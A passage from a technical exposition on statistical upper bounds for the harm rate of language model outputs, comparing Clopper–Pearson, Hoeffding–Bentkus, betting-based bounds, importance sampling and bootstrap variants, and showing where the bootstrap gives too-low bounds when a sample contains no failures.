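Going below the limit requires information that the losses don't contain. If the evaluator knows that no loss can exceed 0.2, for example, the limit is multiplied by 0.2. Without such information, certifying a very small risk takes a very large sample. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a harm probability of one in a million still means about one harmful output a day for a model that answers a million queries daily. Certifying that probability from pass/fail scores alone would take about 3 million outputs without a failure.

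### Losses without a maximum

Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no useful upper bound on the mean exists if the loss has no known maximum and nothing else limits its distribution. The proof again changes the population in a way that will probably not show up in the sample.

Let U be any rule that is valid for every population of nonnegative losses with a finite mean. We can alter any such population by giving a small share ε of the outputs a loss of K. A sample of n outputs from the altered population contains none of these with probability (1 − ε)^n, and in that case it has the same distribution as a sample from the original population. The mean of the altered population is at least εK, so however small ε is, we can make the mean exceed any number B by choosing K large enough.

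Because U must be valid in the altered population, it is below B there with probability at most δ. In the original population, the probability that U is below B is therefore at most δ/(1 − ε)^n. Since ε can be as small as we like, this probability is at most δ. Since B was arbitrary, U must be infinite in at least 95% of samples at δ = 0.05, whatever the original population was.

When losses can't exceed 1, making a share ε of them as large as possible raises the mean by at most ε, so the same argument gives only the modest limit of the last section. Harm measured in dollars has no such built-in maximum, so an evaluator who uses it needs an additional assumption. The simplest is a cap on the loss, but the bound then applies only to the mean of the capped loss, and any harm above the cap isn't counted. A known ceiling on the variance also works, because a rare loss large enough to raise the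 mean substantially would push the variance above that ceiling.

### Bentkus's inequality for graded losses

The exact binomial calculation fails for graded losses because the binomial probability of a low total is not an upper limit on the actual probability. If every loss is exactly 0.1, 500 losses always add up to 50, while a binomial count with the same mean is 50 or lower only about 54% of the time.

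Vidmantas Bentkus showed that multiplying it by e, about 2.718, is enough. If S is the sum of n independent losses between 0 and 1 with mean R, then

P(S ≤ s) ≤ e × P(Bin(n, R) ≤ ⌈s⌉),

where ⌈s⌉ is s rounded up to a whole number. The proof resembles the derivation of the Chernoff bound, in which an exponential curve covers the event of a low total. The exponential can be replaced by a function that is closer to the event itself: max(0, t − S), which is zero above some point t and rises in a straight line below it. This function is convex, so among losses with mean R its average is again largest for pass/fail losses. Markov's inequality then gives

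P(S ≤ s) ≤ E[max(0, t − Bin(n, R))] / (t − s)

for every t above s, and at the best choice of t the right-hand side is at most e times the binomial probability.

Bentkus's inequality beats Chernoff's whenever the Chernoff limit is more than e times the exact probability. For sample A, near the bound, the Chernoff limit of 5.1% is 3.7 times the exact probability of 1.4%, so the Bentkus bound is 0.024, slightly below Chernoff's 0.025. On sample B the Chernoff limit is already exact, so the factor e only loosens the bound, and Bentkus gives 0.008.

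The *Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value* takes whichever limit is smaller. To test whether the risk could be α or higher, given a sample mean m, compute

p = min{exp(−n × kl(min(m, α), α)), e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nm⌉)}

and certify the target α if p is at most δ. Choosing the smaller of two p-values usually requires a correction, because it gives the evaluator two chances to make an error. No correction is needed here because both terms are upper limits on the same probability, that of a sample mean as low as m, so the smaller one is a valid limit too. Searching over α turns the test into an upper bound: 0.024 for sample A and 0.006 for sample B.

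*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers models whose decisions change the population, such as credit-scoring models, and offers this method alongside Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds and a normal approximation.

Clopper–Pearson also works on graded losses if each loss X is first replaced by a random pass or fail, with probability X of failure. The exact bound is then computed from the number of failures. It is valid because the random outcomes have the same mean as the losses. But two evaluators with the same data can get different answers, and the bound is no tighter when the losses have low variance.

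The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound doesn't use the variance either. It gives 0.132 on the last section's clustered toxicity scores, which is better than Chernoff's 0.136 but worse than empirical Bernstein's 0.123.

### Betting against a candidate mean

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives bounds that use the variance without estimating it separately. Suppose someone claims that the mean loss is m. A gambler who thinks the true mean is lower can bet against this claim, and winning a lot of money is strong evidence that the claim is wrong.

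The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before seeing loss number i, the gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 − m), using only the earlier losses. The wealth is then multiplied by

1 + λ(m − X),

where X is the new loss. A loss below m increases the wealth and a loss above m reduces it. The upper limit on λ ensures that even a loss of 1 can't make the wealth negative.

If the true mean is m, then m − X averages zero and the game is fair. If the true mean is higher, the gambler loses money on average. In either case, the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. To prove this, let the gambler stop playing as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. The expected wealth at the end is still at most 1. If the probability of reaching 1/δ were above δ, the expected wealth would be more than δ × 1/δ = 1, a contradiction.

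The evaluator plays this game for every candidate mean m at once and rejects each m whose game reaches a wealth of 1/δ. The upper bound is the largest m not yet rejected. It is too low only if the game for the true mean reached 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ. A two-sided interval adds a second gambler who bets that the mean is higher than m, and m is rejected when either gambler's wealth reaches 2/δ.

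### Betting everything on sample B

At the maximum stake, λ = 1/(1 − m), the gambler risks everything on each output. The factor simplifies to (1 − X)/(1 − m), so after n zeros the wealth is 1/(1 − m)^n. It reaches 1/δ when (1 − m)^n ≤ δ, or m ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n). Betting everything on sample B therefore gives the lowest bound any valid method can give.

For other samples, the same calculation gives a closed formula:

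U = 1 − δ^(1/n) × G,

where G is the geometric mean of the values 1 − X. On the clustered toxicity scores it gives 0.107, well below empirical Bernstein's 0.123. On sample A it gives 1, because a single failure wipes out the gambler's entire wealth and a wealth of zero can never recover.

The stake therefore matters a great deal. The table shows what happens if the gambler always bets the same share of the maximum:

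| Upper bound, 95% confidence | Sample A | Sample B | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.021 | 0.006 | not applicable |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.132 |
| Betting 10% of the maximum | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.151 |
| Betting 50% | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.111 |
| Betting 90% | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.107 |
| Betting 100% | 1 | 0.006 | 0.107 |

All four betting rules are valid if the evaluator chooses one before seeing the data. The best share for sample A would have been about 60%, which would have given the Chernoff bound. On any pass/fail data, the best constant stake in hindsight gives the Chernoff bound, so constant stakes can't beat Clopper–Pearson. The gains from betting come when losses are graded rather than pass/fail.

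In practice the gambler uses the earlier losses to decide how much to bet. For a fixed sample size, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a stake inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the losses so far. They also cap the stake at a half or three quarters of the maximum, which protects against ruin but loosens the bound on clean samples. On sample B, a one-sided bound can't go below 0.012 with the cap at a half, or 0.008 with the cap at three quarters.

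Kotte uses a similar test on language model outputs. At strict targets, the test certified more configurations than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein. Because the stake λ is at most 0.5 and the first bet is zero, certifying a 1% risk at δ = 0.05 would take at least 602 outputs with no failures, about twice the 299 required by Clopper–Pearson.

### Stopping early, and the order of the outputs

Ville's inequality holds throughout the game, so the evaluator can check the wealth after every output and then decide whether to stop. With betting, the evaluator who found one failure in 299 outputs could have kept testing without invalidating the bound.

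This freedom has a drawback. If the gambler always bets half the maximum against a failure rate of 1%, each harmless output raises the gambler's wealth by about 0.5% and each failure halves it.

| Failures so far | Outputs needed, Clopper–Pearson | Outputs needed, betting half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 595 |
| 1 | 473 | 734 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,288 |

The Clopper–Pearson column is correct only if the sample size is fixed in advance, while the betting column remains correct if sampling stops at any of these points. For each failure, the gambler needs about 138 additional harmless outputs, regardless of when the failure occurs.

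Betting bounds also don't require full independence. They hold as long as each loss has expected value R given all earlier losses. The variance, for instance, may change during the evaluation, even in response to earlier results.

A drawback is that the bound can depend on the order of the outputs. With a constant stake the order makes no difference, because the wealth is a product of the same factors. But if the gambler adjusts the stakes, the final wealth can depend on when the informative losses come. An evaluator who tried several orders and reported the lowest bound would invalidate the guarantee.

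If the losses are independent, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest shuffling them many times and averaging the final wealth over the shuffles. The average still has an expected value of at most 1, so the test remains valid by Markov's inequality, but the evaluator can no longer stop at any time. In their experience with a related interval, averaging neither helped nor hurt. Kotte instead takes the lowest wealth over 22 orders chosen in advance, which keeps the test valid but makes it more conservative.

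### Recent betting rules

The normal approximation gives a two-sided 95% margin of 1.96σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. In large samples, the margin of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's closed-form interval approaches σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n). At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 2.72σ/√n, which is 39% wider than the normal margin. Researchers have recently pursued two approaches to closing this gap while keeping the guarantee at every sample size.

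*STaR-Bets* (2025) recalculates the target at each point in the game from how much wealth the gambler still needs and how many outputs remain. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, show that this narrows the interval in simulations but still leaves it wider than the normal approximation as n grows.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas close the gap with their own rule for choosing stakes. The gambler only needs to reach the threshold by the end, so wealth beyond it is wasted. The best test for normally distributed data ends by either rejecting m or not, and at each point in the sample one can compute the probability that it will reject if m is the true mean. The gambler chooses stakes so that the wealth, as a share of the threshold, follows this probability. For independent losses, the width of the resulting interval approaches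 that of the normal approximation, yet the interval is valid at every n.

They compared 99% intervals on nine distributions. For large enough samples, their interval was always narrower than that of *STaR-Bets* and about as narrow as one that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005, the best earlier method in such comparisons. Unlike Gaffke's interval, theirs does not require independent losses. A version that also draws a random number to lower the threshold was narrower than both, but its result cannot be reproduced from the data alone.

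On an all-zero sample, the new rule's deterministic bound stays above the limit of 1 − δ^(1/n). This is because its variance estimate starts at 1/4, so with 500 outputs and 95% confidence its first stake is only about a fifth of the maximum. Later stakes can reach the maximum, but the bound still stays above the limit. The rule also requires n in advance.

*Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) proposes another interval for independent losses, one that always contains the sample mean. Betting intervals that permanently discard every rejected m can miss the sample mean, because a value rejected early can turn out to be the mean of the full sample.

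### When failures are too rare for plain sampling

All these bounds use only the scores of outputs drawn from the model as deployed. An evaluator with access to the model's internals also knows the probability of each token, and therefore of any complete response. Two proposals from 2026 use these probabilities to study failures that plain sampling would almost never find.

Nazeri and colleagues represent all possible responses to a fixed prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. They assume that once a partial response is harmful, every continuation is harmful too, so the search can stop there and count the probability of the whole branch. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far is a lower bound on the probability of harm. This bound holds with certainty for the chosen classifier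 and sampling settings because it has no sampling error. The algorithm uses the model's internal activations to predict where harmful branches are, but a bad prediction only makes the bound looser.

This lower bound can show that a model misses a safety target, but it can't certify that a model meets one. For the upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson. In their experiments, each method could generate about 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling never found a harmful response, so the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals had a lower limit of 0 and upper limits between 0.038 and 0.284, which correspond to samples of about 11 to 95 responses. The tree search usually found a positive lower bound, but never one above 1.4 in a million. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by at least four orders of magnitude. An upper bound from the tree itself would require finding harmless responses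 that together cover nearly all of the probability, which is unrealistic for long, varied text.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm instead of bounding it. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When it chose the most likely token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random responses per request, it produced at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

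To avoid generating so many responses, they use *importance sampling*. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that is more likely to cause harm, and correct for the alteration with a weight:

w = (probability of the response under the original model) / (probability under the altered model).

If the altered model produces a response 100 times as often as the original, that response's weight w is 1/100. The average of w times the pass/fail loss is an unbiased estimate of the original model's harm probability. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates agree with those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

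They don't report confidence intervals for these estimates. The only interval they mention is a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for plain sampling, which runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018 for 10 harmful responses in 10,000 (the paper misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the estimate of 10⁻³). Some of their importance-sampling estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too small for 10,000 plain samples to check. Such an estimate would be much too low if the original model fails in a way that the altered model rarely does, because the sample would then contain no sign of the problem, as with sample B.

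### Large weights and range-based bounds

Applying the earlier methods to importance-weighted losses gives loose upper bounds when the weights can be large. A weighted loss can range from 0 to the largest possible weight W, instead of from 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's margin, the additive term of empirical Bernstein and the limit for an all-zero sample are all proportional to W. With 500 responses and W = 100, Hoeffding's margin would be 5.5, which is useless for a probability.

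W is the largest weight any harmful response could have, not the largest in the sample. A weight is a product of ratios, one per token, so it can become enormous. Angell and colleagues mix the original model's token probabilities into those of the altered model. If the two are mixed in equal shares, no ratio can exceed 2, but over 100 tokens the product can still reach 2^100, or about 10^30. They also consider switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes all later ratios 1. With a switch after five tokens, W would be at most 32.

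Small weights lower the limit. If an evaluator could prove that the altered model produces every harmful response at least 100 times as often as the original, W would be 0.01 and the limit for 500 zeros would fall from 0.006 to 0.00006. This is hard to prove because it must hold for all harmful responses, including those nobody has seen.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights with a known maximum. Its method decides which questions to leave to a language model and which to send to human annotators. To save money, it obtains the correct answer for each test question only with probability p and gives the loss on those questions a weight of 1/p. With p = 0.1 and 500 questions, the evaluator pays for about 50 answers. Hoeffding's margin for the weighted losses is then 0.55, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary sample of 50 labelled questions. Empirical Bernstein's margin includes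 a term of 0.17 in addition to the term that depends on the variance. Zeng and colleagues use a normal approximation by default, which doesn't depend on the range but is valid only as the sample grows. They name Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein as alternatives with a finite-sample guarantee.

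## How the bootstrap produces an upper bound, and when the bound is too low

The bounds in the last two sections hold for every population that their assumptions allow. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, treats the sample as the population and measures how much the risk varies among new samples drawn from it. It gives an upper bound of 0.018 on sample A, below the exact bound of 0.021, and an upper bound of 0 on sample B. No valid method can give a bound of 0 on sample B.

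### The percentile bound

The simplest version needs only a random number generator. To get an upper bound at confidence 1−δ from n losses:

1. Draw n losses at random from the sample, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. This is a *resample*.
2. Compute the risk of the resample, for example its mean.
3. Repeat both steps many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the results and report their 1−δ quantile. For 95% confidence, this is the 9,500th of the 10,000 values.

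For pass/fail losses, the bootstrap bound can be calculated without simulation. Each draw from sample A picks a failure with probability 1%, so the number of failures in a resample is binomial with n = 500 and p = 0.01. About 93.3% of resamples contain 8 or fewer failures, and 96.9% contain 9 or fewer. The 95% quantile is therefore 9 failures, and the bound is 9/500 = 0.018.

The percentile bound fixes the rate at 1% and varies the count, whereas Clopper–Pearson keeps the count at 5 failures and varies the true rate. A model with a true rate of 1.8% produces 5 or fewer failures in 500 outputs about 11% of the time, so sample A does not rule out that rate at 95% confidence.

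### More resamples are not more data

The number of resamples controls only the simulation noise, which is how much the bound changes between runs on the same data. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) calculates that a two-sided 95% interval needs about 15,000 resamples to have a 95% chance of leaving between 2.25% and 2.75% of the bootstrap distribution beyond each end, where the intended share is 2.5%. He recommends 10,000 for routine use. For a one-sided 95% bound, the same calculation gives about 7,300. With only 1,000 resamples, the share beyond the reported bound could easily be from 3.6% to 6.4% instead of the intended 5%.

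Even infinitely many resamples would give 0.018 on sample A, because 0.018 is the exact quantile of the binomial distribution. Coverage depends on how well the 500 outputs represent the population. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used 10,000 resamples throughout its simulations, and its bootstrap intervals still missed the true value too often on small sets of questions.

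The violation rate across random splits of one pool of data is easy to confuse with the rate across fresh pools. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a method by randomly splitting one pool into two halves 500 times. The paper notes that zero violations in 500 trials is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.6%, and that an earlier version with 50 trials could only support 6%. This tenfold improvement required no new scored answers. The 0.6% describes further splits of the same pool, and a fresh pool from the same population could have a higher violation rate.

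### The argument for validity

The argument for the bootstrap has two premises. The first is that the sample's distribution approaches the population's as the sample size n grows, meaning that for any threshold, the share of sampled losses at or below it approaches the share in the population. This follows from the law of large numbers if the outputs are independent.

The second premise is that the risk depends smoothly on the distribution, meaning a small change in the distribution causes a small and roughly proportional change in the risk. The mean satisfies this premise, but the largest possible loss does not. About 63% of resamples contain the largest loss in the sample and so have the same maximum, and no resample can exceed it. The true maximum may be far higher, and Hesterberg notes that the bootstrap fails altogether in this case.

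Let m be the sample mean, m* the mean of a resample and R the true risk. If both premises hold and the variance is finite, √n(m − R) approaches a normal distribution as n grows, and √n(m* − m), with the data held fixed, approaches the same one (He, Lam and Yan, 2026, *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap*). The method relies on these two limits. We can't observe the true error m − R, but we can approximate its distribution by simulating the resampling error m* − m as often as we like.

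Let q be the δ-quantile of m* − m. If m* − m is distributed approximately like m − R, then m − R falls below q in about a fraction δ of samples. In the rest, R is at most m − q, which is called the *basic* bootstrap bound. In sample A, the 5% quantile of m* is 2 failures, or 0.004, so q is 0.004 − 0.010 = −0.006 and the bound is 0.010 + 0.006 = 0.016.

The percentile bound adds the upper quantile of m* − m to the sample mean, whereas the basic bound, which follows more directly from the argument, subtracts the lower quantile. The two bounds agree in the limit because the normal distribution is symmetric, but at n = 500 they differ, and the percentile bound is better.

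### Skewness and the speed of convergence

When failures are rare, the distribution of losses is very asymmetric, with nearly all losses at 0 and a few at 1, and this links a sample's mean to its standard deviation. A sample that happens to contain few failures has a low value of both, so an upper bound computed from it starts too low and adds too small a margin. A good upper bound needs a larger margin to make up for such samples.

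Hesterberg gives formulas that show how much further. Let s be the sample standard deviation, z the normal quantile (1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence) and κ the skewness of the losses divided by 6√n. For large n,

percentile bound ≈ m + (s/√n) × (z + κ(z² − 1)),

skewness-corrected bound ≈ m + (s/√n) × (z + κ(2z² + 1)).

At this confidence level, the percentile bound makes only about a quarter of the required correction. In sample A the skewness is 9.8 and κ is 0.073. The formulas give 0.0179 and 0.0194, so skewness explains about half of the gap between the percentile bound and the exact 0.021. The rest comes from smaller terms and from failures being counted in whole numbers.

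For rare failures, κ is approximately 1/(6√k), where k is the number of failures in the sample, so the number of outputs hardly matters by itself. With 5 failures in 500,000 outputs, the percentile bound is still 1.8 times the observed rate, and the exact bound is 2.1 times the observed rate.

κ shrinks like 1/√n, so the error in the one-sided coverage of the percentile and basic bounds does too. The studentized and BCa versions described below correct for skewness, and their error shrinks like 1/n. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, credit Peter Hall with establishing this rate for BCa in 1988, and Babu and Singh with first proving it for the studentized version in 1983. Quadrupling the sample halves an error of order 1/√n and quarters one of order 1/n. These rates don't determine the size of the error at any particular n.

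Two-sided percentile intervals have a smaller coverage error, of order 1/n, because they miss the true value too often at one end and too rarely at the other, and these errors partly cancel. This cancellation doesn't help with a deployment decision, which uses only the upper end.

To prove the faster rate, He and colleagues assume that the statistic is a smooth function of averages, that the data have enough finite moments, and that they satisfy Cramér's condition, which requires the absolute value of the average of exp(itX) to stay below some number less than 1 as t grows. For a pass/fail loss, this average is 1 − R + R exp(it), which equals 1 whenever t is a multiple of 2π. The theorem therefore does not apply to pass/fail losses, the most common kind in safety evaluations.

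When a sample of n = 500 outputs contains 2 failures, the percentile bound is exactly 1%. If the true rate is 1.00%, a bound of 1% is just high enough, and the method gives a bound that is too low in only 4.0% of samples. If the true rate is 1.01%, samples with 2 failures also give a bound that is too low, and the share of samples with too low a bound jumps to 11.9%. These jumps shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, whichever bootstrap variant the evaluator uses.

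### What the variants change

The *studentized* bootstrap, also called bootstrap-t, divides each resampling error by the resample's own standard error:

T* = (m* − m) / (s*/√n).

The bound is m minus s/√n times the δ-quantile of T*. Resamples with few failures have small standard errors, so their T* is strongly negative. This lowers the quantile and raises the bound, as the skewness correction requires. In sample A the 5% quantile of T* is −2.13, compared with −1.645 for a normal distribution, and the bound rises to 0.019.

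DiCiccio and Efron warn that this method can be numerically unstable, as it is for Sample A. Raising the confidence to 97.5% moves the relevant quantile from resamples with 2 failures to resamples with 1, and the bound jumps to 0.028, above Clopper–Pearson's 0.023. At 99.5% the method gives no finite bound, because 0.7% of resamples contain no failures and have a standard error of zero.

Computing time can be a problem too. The mean has a simple formula for its standard error, but many other statistics do not, so each resample needs its own resamples to estimate the standard error. With a thousand resamples at each level, the statistic must be computed a million times. He and colleagues prove that a modified version keeps the 1/n rate with a small fixed number of inner resamples. They recommend three to five, which makes the intervals somewhat wider.

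*BCa*, short for bias-corrected and accelerated, still reports a quantile of the resampled values but changes the level from 1−δ to

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of resamples whose value lies below the original one. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes with the true value, and for a mean it equals κ. If both are zero, BCa reduces to the percentile bound.

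Two programs can report different BCa bounds for the same data because they may count ties differently when computing z₀. In sample A, 44.0% of resamples have fewer than 5 failures and 17.6% have exactly 5. DiCiccio and Efron's formula counts only those with fewer than 5, so z₀ is negative. This cancels the effect of the acceleration, and the bound remains 0.018. The formula in the manual of the statistics program MedCalc also counts half of the ties, which gives a small positive z₀, a level of 97.9% and a bound of 0.020.

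The *Bayesian* bootstrap gives each loss a random continuous weight instead of a whole number of copies. The weights add up to 1 and follow a Dirichlet distribution, which in the standard version makes all sets of weights equally likely. *Taming Variability* (2025) uses Dirichlet weights to average the losses of language model outputs, and proves that the variance of such an average is proportional to the variance of the losses in the sample. In the standard version, the variance of the average equals the variance of the losses divided by n + 1. The ordinary bootstrap divides by n instead, so the bounds are nearly the same, but the continuous weights prevent ties among the averages unless all the losses are equal.

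The *smoothed* bootstrap adds a little random noise to every draw. When the statistic is a median, Hesterberg uses noise with a standard deviation of s/√n to fill the gaps between data points, and reports a modest improvement. For a mean, the noise nearly averages out, and for pass/fail data it creates impossible loss values.

| Upper bound, 95% confidence | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.021 | 0.006 |
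| Basic | 0.016 | 0 |
| Percentile | 0.018 | 0 |
| Bayesian | 0.018 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 0.018 | 0 |
| BCa | 0.018 or 0.020 | 0 |
| Studentized | 0.019 | undefined |

### No failures in the sample, none in any resample

Every resample of sample B consists of zeros, so the bootstrap upper bound is 0, and none of the variants gives a positive bound. BCa changes the percentile level, but every percentile is 0. The Bayesian bootstrap reweights zeros, the smoothed bootstrap adds noise with a standard deviation of zero, and the studentized bootstrap divides zero by zero.

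Suppose the true failure rate is 0.2%. The probability of no failures in 500 outputs is 0.998^500, or about 37%, and the percentile bound is then 0, which is too low. A single failure raises the bound to 0.6%, which is above the true rate. The bound is therefore too low about 37% of the time, when it should be too low at most 5% of the time. At a true rate of 0.02%, it is too low about 90% of the time.

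A larger sample moves this problem to lower failure rates but doesn't remove it. If a model fails on average once in n outputs, a sample of n outputs will contain no failures about 37% of the time, whether n is 500 or 5 million. This is consistent with the asymptotic theorem, which assumes a fixed failure rate as n grows. But the evaluator doesn't know the failure rate, so they can't tell from a sample with no failures whether n is large enough.

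A certification rule that releases a model whenever its bootstrap bound is at or below α will release every model whose sample contains no harmful outputs, no matter how small α and the sample are. A model that produces harmful outputs 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of producing none in a sample of 10, and it would then pass even if α were one in a million.

For pass/fail losses, adding one failure to the sample repairs the Bayesian bootstrap bound. With k failures among n outputs, the total weight that the Bayesian bootstrap puts on failures follows a Beta(k, n − k) distribution. With the extra failure, it follows Beta(k + 1, n − k), whose 1−δ quantile is exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound. The extra failure raises the bound from 0 to 0.006 on sample B and from 0.018 to 0.021 on sample A. It represents the worst output that the evaluator might have missed, so adding it requires knowing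 how large a loss can be.

For small evaluations, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior on the failure rate, which amounts to adding one failure and one pass to the data. They also point out that the usual interval based on the normal distribution has the same defect as the bootstrap, shrinking to a single point when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

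### How far the defence holds

The bootstrap can be nearly exact when n is large and failures are common. It also applies to almost any statistic and doesn't require a known range for the loss.

With 200 failures in 500 outputs, the bootstrap's percentile bound is 0.436, close to the exact bound of 0.437 and tighter than Hoeffding's 0.455. On the clustered toxicity scores, the bootstrap gives about 0.104 if the scores are roughly symmetric, compared with 0.107 from the best betting rule and 0.123 from empirical Bernstein. The bootstrap's coverage should be close to 95% here, and an evaluator who requires a finite-sample guarantee gets a looser bound.

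The sample may need to be very large. For exponentially distributed data, which have a skewness of 2, Hesterberg estimates that the percentile interval needs 2,383 observations to bring the error probability at each end within 10% of its nominal value, while bootstrap-t needs only 101. Since the leading error depends on skewness divided by √n, the percentile interval would need roughly 4,200 outputs for a pass/fail loss with a 10% failure rate and 58,000 for one with a 1% rate. Both figures ignore the jumps caused by whole-number counts. DiCiccio and Efron concede that the refined methods' gains in small samples have been less striking when, as here, nothing is known about the shape of the distribution.

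The claim about other statistics is mostly right, and is probably the main reason the method is popular. An evaluator who reports a median, a ratio or a translation score needs only a program that computes the statistic, not a new formula. But resampling repeats any bias in the statistic without revealing it. *SHIFT* (2026) estimates how an outcome changes with the dose of a treatment by fitting a smoothed curve. In one of its settings, the percentile interval contained the true value only about 18% of the time. Its suggested remedies include less smoothing and an explicit bias correction, which would change the estimate itself. BCa raised coverage by 5 percentage points in one setting and lowered it by 13 in another.

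The bootstrap can be calculated without a known range for the losses, but whether its bound is valid still depends on how large the losses can be. A rare, enormous loss that is missing from the sample is missing from every resample too, and the percentile bound on the mean can never exceed the largest loss in the sample. Bahadur and Savage showed that no useful valid bound exists for losses without any limit, and this applies to the bootstrap as well. In such cases the bootstrap still gives a small, plausible number, which is arguably worse than a range-based bound that is valid but too large to be useful. The same problem affects importance-weighted estimates with very large weights.

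### The bootstrap in current evaluation practice

Some evaluation software now computes bootstrap intervals by default. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), an open-source framework for scoring very large sets of model outputs, attaches one to every metric, using 1,000 resamples unless the user changes the setting. It offers percentile and BCa intervals, as well as formulas such as the Wilson interval for proportions. The Wilson interval is approximate, but its upper bound stays above zero when there are no failures. On sample B, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.0054, slightly below the 0.00597 that any valid bound must reach.

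*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) studies how language models reason under a limit on output length. It computes 95% bootstrap bands from 200 resamples of its questions, so each edge of a band depends on about five resamples. It uses 4,000 resamples to compare methods. The paper notes that the bands leave out the uncertainty from choosing the statistical model.

The bootstrap is not the standard method, however. Mitra writes that many frameworks report only a single number, and that those that report intervals often use simple formulas. According to Bowyer and colleagues, language model evaluations that include error bars mostly use the normal approximation.

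An interval computed by a program also needs checking. Mitra's worked example prints a score of 0.234 on 10,000 examples with a 95% interval from 0.218 to 0.251. For scores between 0 and 1 with that mean, the standard error can't exceed 0.0042, so the interval should run at most from about 0.226 to 0.242. The printed interval is twice as wide and would fit a sample of about 2,500. The example also selects BCa for all its metrics, including exact match, a pass/fail score. If the model got every answer in a test set right, the exact-match scores would have no variation from which BCa could compute an interval.

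## Measured coverage at the sample sizes of language model evaluations

Asymptotic theory doesn't give an interval's coverage at a given sample size, but simulation can measure it. The experimenter picks a population with a known mean, draws many samples from it, computes an interval from each and counts how many intervals contain the mean. In two such studies of language model scores, bootstrap intervals were too narrow for samples of up to about 100 outputs. Both studies concern two-sided intervals, and few of their simulated failure rates are below 2%, so applying their results to an upper bound on rare harm requires further calculation.

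### A three-way comparison in reinforcement learning

An earlier comparison comes from reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions and its *return* is the total reward from one run, or *trajectory*. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) wanted to replace a policy only if they had 95% confidence that the new one was at least as good. They had trajectories only from the old policy, so they reweighted the returns by importance sampling and computed a lower bound on the new policy's expected return.

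They tried three bounds. The first was Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, applied after capping every weighted return at a value c, which they chose using a twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. Capping doesn't work for an upper bound on a loss, because it would understate the worst harm. The second was Student's t-test, which treats the sample mean as normally distributed, and the third was the BCa bootstrap with 2,000 resamples.

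Thomas and colleagues measured error rates on samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, whose long upper tail resembles that of weighted returns. Each bound had an allowed error rate of 5%. Over 100,000 trials, the bound from the concentration inequality was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while BCa's stayed close to 5% at every sample size.

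The result is encouraging for BCa, but when data have a long upper tail, a lower bound is easier to get right than an upper bound. A lower bound fails when the sample mean is too high, and such samples also tend to have a high standard deviation, which widens the margin. An upper bound on a rare loss fails when the sample mean is too low, and the standard deviation then tends to be low as well, which makes the margin too narrow. With 20 values from this gamma distribution, the leading skewness correction gives the t-test an error rate of roughly 1.5% for a lower bound and 8.5% for an upper bound. The gamma distribution is also continuous and has a skewness of only 1.4, compared with 9.8 for sample A.

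BCa needed much less data than the concentration inequality. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, an improved policy was approved with 900 trajectories using the concentration inequality, 400 using a variant that guards against overfitting, and as few as 50 using BCa. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the reduction as an order of magnitude. Some of it may come from the search for a better policy, because the same bound was also used to choose which candidate to test.

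In the full experiments, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car, whichever bound it used, and never in the other two tasks. These rates don't measure coverage, because a bound that misses the true return causes a wrong approval only if the candidate is worse than the old policy. Performance rose in all three tasks, so most candidates were probably better. One task, choosing advertisements for website visitors, had only 10 runs, and zero errors in 10 independent runs is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% per run.

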